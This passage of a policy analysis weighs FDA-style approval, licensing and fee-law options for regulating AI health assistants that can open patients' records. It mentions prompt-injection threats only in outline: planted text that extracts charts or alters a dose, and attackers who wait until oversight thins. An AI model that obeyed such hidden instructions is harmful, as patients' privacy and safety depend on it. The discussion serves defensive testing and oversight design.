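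### Does FDA-style approval suit AI?

Scholars have debated an "FDA for AI" mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a requirement for some minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's system would suit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put good probabilities on the harms, risks can spread from one place to another, and many actors share the work of building and deploying a model.

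These objections are weaker against a check on record-connected assistants. "Any function that can open a person's medical records" is a much clearer product definition than "frontier model", and testers can stage and count the main harms (a leaked chart, a false dose). The fourth difficulty remains, because OpenAI, b.well, a hospital's records vendor and the patient's own settings all affect whether an attack succeeds, and a licence for OpenAI alone would not control the others. A required model file would help by making at least the model's developer share what it knows.

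Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop were more favourable in *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They compared foundation models to the FDA's class III devices, such as pacemakers, and argued that the models are at least as complex and that their risks could be as severe. They wanted developers to have to prove their models safe and regulators to keep examining the models after release. The comparison is a good argument for scrutiny, but class III review would be far more than is needed to find out whether a chatbot obeys hidden instructions.

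*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell, argues for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation but says several preparatory steps are necessary before regulators apply it to frontier models. Health assistants also require preparation, because the FDA would have no settled test or passing score if a law required it to judge their resistance to prompt injection next month.

### Licensing software like a clinician

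A 2026 proposal in *JAMA* would license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. Licensing could improve any of the four designs because a licence can start narrow and expand. A regulator can also restrict or suspend a licence without having to prove that it should never have been granted.

Utah has tried something like this with prescribing. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines.

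The stages are a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, which should turn up among the first few hundred patients. They are less useful against an attacker, who can wait until the stage when only weekly samples are checked. The pilot's best security measure may be its short list of permitted drugs. Even if a hostile message manipulates Nolla's AI, the prescription can only be for a topical acne treatment. A federal licence could similarly let an assistant explain any medicine at first, but bar it from changing doses or sending records until it had passed harder tests.

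However, human licensing is a poor guide to suspending a model, because a suspended rheumatologist's patients can see a colleague, whereas suspending a model stops every copy. In mid-2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked access for all users, according to the Cato Institute. The Institute for Law & AI calls the decision a "de facto licensing regime". A hospital that ran its assistant on one of those models would have had to replace it quickly. FRONTIER's July text addresses this problem rather well, because it would let Commerce restrict particular uses of a model or means of access to it without restricting its other uses.

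### Will developers just drop the health label?

Developers could escape a rule for products called "health assistants" by changing the name. A rule based on access to medical records is harder to avoid, because a developer can't sync a patient's chart without connecting to a record system.

A developer could still avoid the check by removing the connection. The arthritis patient might then download her records as a PDF and paste them into ordinary chat, which no one had examined. The letter inside the PDF could still change her dose, but an attacker who hijacked the conversation would have less to steal, because the chatbot would receive one file at a time and have no standing access to her chart.

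Only the model review, or an expanded HIPAA interpreted broadly, would cover ordinary chat. People probably ask most health questions there, so a check on record connections would protect those with the most data exposed but miss the larger number who only type a question.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

Requiring a review before every update would be dangerous if it delayed fixes. When testers find that a planted sentence can extract patients' charts, OpenAI should be able to block the attack the same evening, rather than wait for an 85-day review like UpDoc's.

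Under current device law, the FDA generally doesn't require a new submission when a developer changes ordinary device software only to strengthen cybersecurity. A chatbot rule could likewise let developers add filters, tighten permissions or switch off a feature without a new submission, provided they tell the FDA afterwards.

Retraining is harder to exempt. A new model that a developer calls a security fix might be one, but it could also give different answers about methotrexate. A workable rule would let the developer release a retrained model in an emergency after rerunning the approved attack tests, and require it to submit the results within a few days. The FDA could order the developer to return to the old model or disconnect the assistant from health records. Patients would be exposed to an unreviewed model for a short time, but that seems better than leaving a known vulnerability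 in place.

### Who would do the work, and who would pay?

The quality of a pre-release review depends on the people available to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. Developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

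Under normal device review, a missed deadline has the opposite effect, because the maker cannot sell the device until the FDA authorizes it. This protects patients, but it also means that products wait longer when there are too few examiners. The FDA has expert device reviewers, but few of its submissions have involved language models, and it competes for security specialists with companies that pay far more. In March 2025, HHS announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said device reviewers would be spared, but they also depend on other staff.

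A new agency would have less to start from. A post on the forum LessWrong makes this complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The June draft from which FRONTIER grew left auditing to private organisations. It would have required large developers to undergo twice-yearly audits by licensed organisations, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The government would still need staff who could judge the quality of those audits.

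Using private testers eases the shortage, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, objects that evaluators who need no licence will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Under FRONTIER, evaluators would need a licence and could lose it if the models they verified turned out badly. An FDA scheme could go further by having the agency assign testers, paid from a common fund, so that OpenAI could not choose its own.

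The computing is cheap by comparison. If a tester ran each of 500 planted texts 300 times, enough to detect failure rates of around 1%, the 150,000 conversations would cost $7,500 at five cents each. Most of the money would go to people who can invent attacks that nobody has published and decide which failures could hurt a patient.

OpenAI could afford even a costly examination, but the company behind the arthritis program might not. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA's standard fee for a 510(k) was about $26,000, or about $6,500 for a small business, and the fee is usually a small part of the cost of preparing a submission. A required model file would help smaller companies by moving part of the testing to the model's developer, unless the developer raised its prices to cover the work. A security-only rule could also help them, and reward safer design, by offering a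 less demanding review for products that send the model only test results and cap every dose in ordinary code.

A blanket exemption for small companies would be a mistake. A startup with 20 employees can hold a million people's records.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. After that, there may be no seller left to regulate. FRONTIER's July text would treat releasing weights as a change that can require a new risk report. A later emergency order from Commerce would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted in concert with them, and by default it would cover modified versions of the model. A clinic that had downloaded a copy a year earlier and ran it independently would not obviously be bound, and Commerce might not know the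 copy existed.

A check on products works better here than a check on models. If a company offers patients an assistant built on a downloaded model, that company can still file a submission, and the FDA can refuse it. Because the company holds the weights, the model can't change without its knowledge, as it could for a customer of OpenAI's API. If the original developer would not submit test results, the company could test its own copy and submit the results under the required model file.

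None of the designs would cover a patient who runs a model on her own laptop to read her own letters. That gap is probably tolerable, because only her chart is at risk and a law requiring her to get permission would be hard to enforce and even harder to justify.

### What a pass would mean to a patient

A patient who reads that the government has checked an assistant's security may connect records she would otherwise have withheld, and may also trust its advice on doses. If the check were weak, she could be worse off than with no check. Even a good check would go out of date as attackers learned new methods.

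The risk is greatest with the security-only device rule, because the FDA's name would be on a product whose medical answers the agency had never assessed. Existing rules treat it as misleading to suggest that a 510(k) clearance means official approval. Congress could set a stricter rule here by forbidding developers to advertise a security pass as evidence of medical quality. It could also make each pass expire after six months, or when the developer replaces the model.

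The objection has less force because patients are not cautious now. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, trusting OpenAI's promises and their own experience. A check that found and fixed the worst weaknesses could do some good even if it also made people a little too confident. Most patients would never read published failure rates, but hospitals could use them to compare products.

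### The 2027 device fee law

Congress will have a convenient occasion to change device law in 2027, when the law authorising the FDA's device fees expires on 30 September. Makers pay these fees when they submit devices, and the money helps pay reviewers. The law comes up for renewal every five years, and members of both parties usually want it to pass because the FDA needs the fees for ordinary reviews.

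That makes the fee renewal attractive to anyone with a smaller proposal about devices. The 2017 renewal also created the category of over-the-counter hearing aids. In September 2022, Congress renewed the fees without most of the extra provisions that senators had proposed. Section 524B became law that December in a large spending package, after lawmakers had considered it during the fee negotiations. A security rule for health assistants could pass as part of a fee renewal or a spending package, or it could fail, as the laboratory-test reforms that senators proposed in 2022 did.

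The two device designs suit the fee law best because they would amend the same Act. The fees could also solve part of the staffing problem. Congress could charge general-purpose developers for security reviews and let the FDA spend the money on specialists, without taking examiners away from pacemaker reviews.

A wider HIPAA would fit less well in the device-fee renewal, but the Senate health committee, which handles FDA fees, has already approved Cassidy's bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles both the fee law and FRONTIER, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows the July bill pending there. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would be a large addition to a law about device fees, and opponents of the regulator could threaten to hold up the whole renewal.

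The timetable is tight because the FDA negotiates the fees and its performance goals with the device industry and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic do not usually take part in those negotiations. Device makers might welcome a rule that made their AI suppliers disclose more, but they would be less keen on one that delayed the whole package while Congress debated chatbots.
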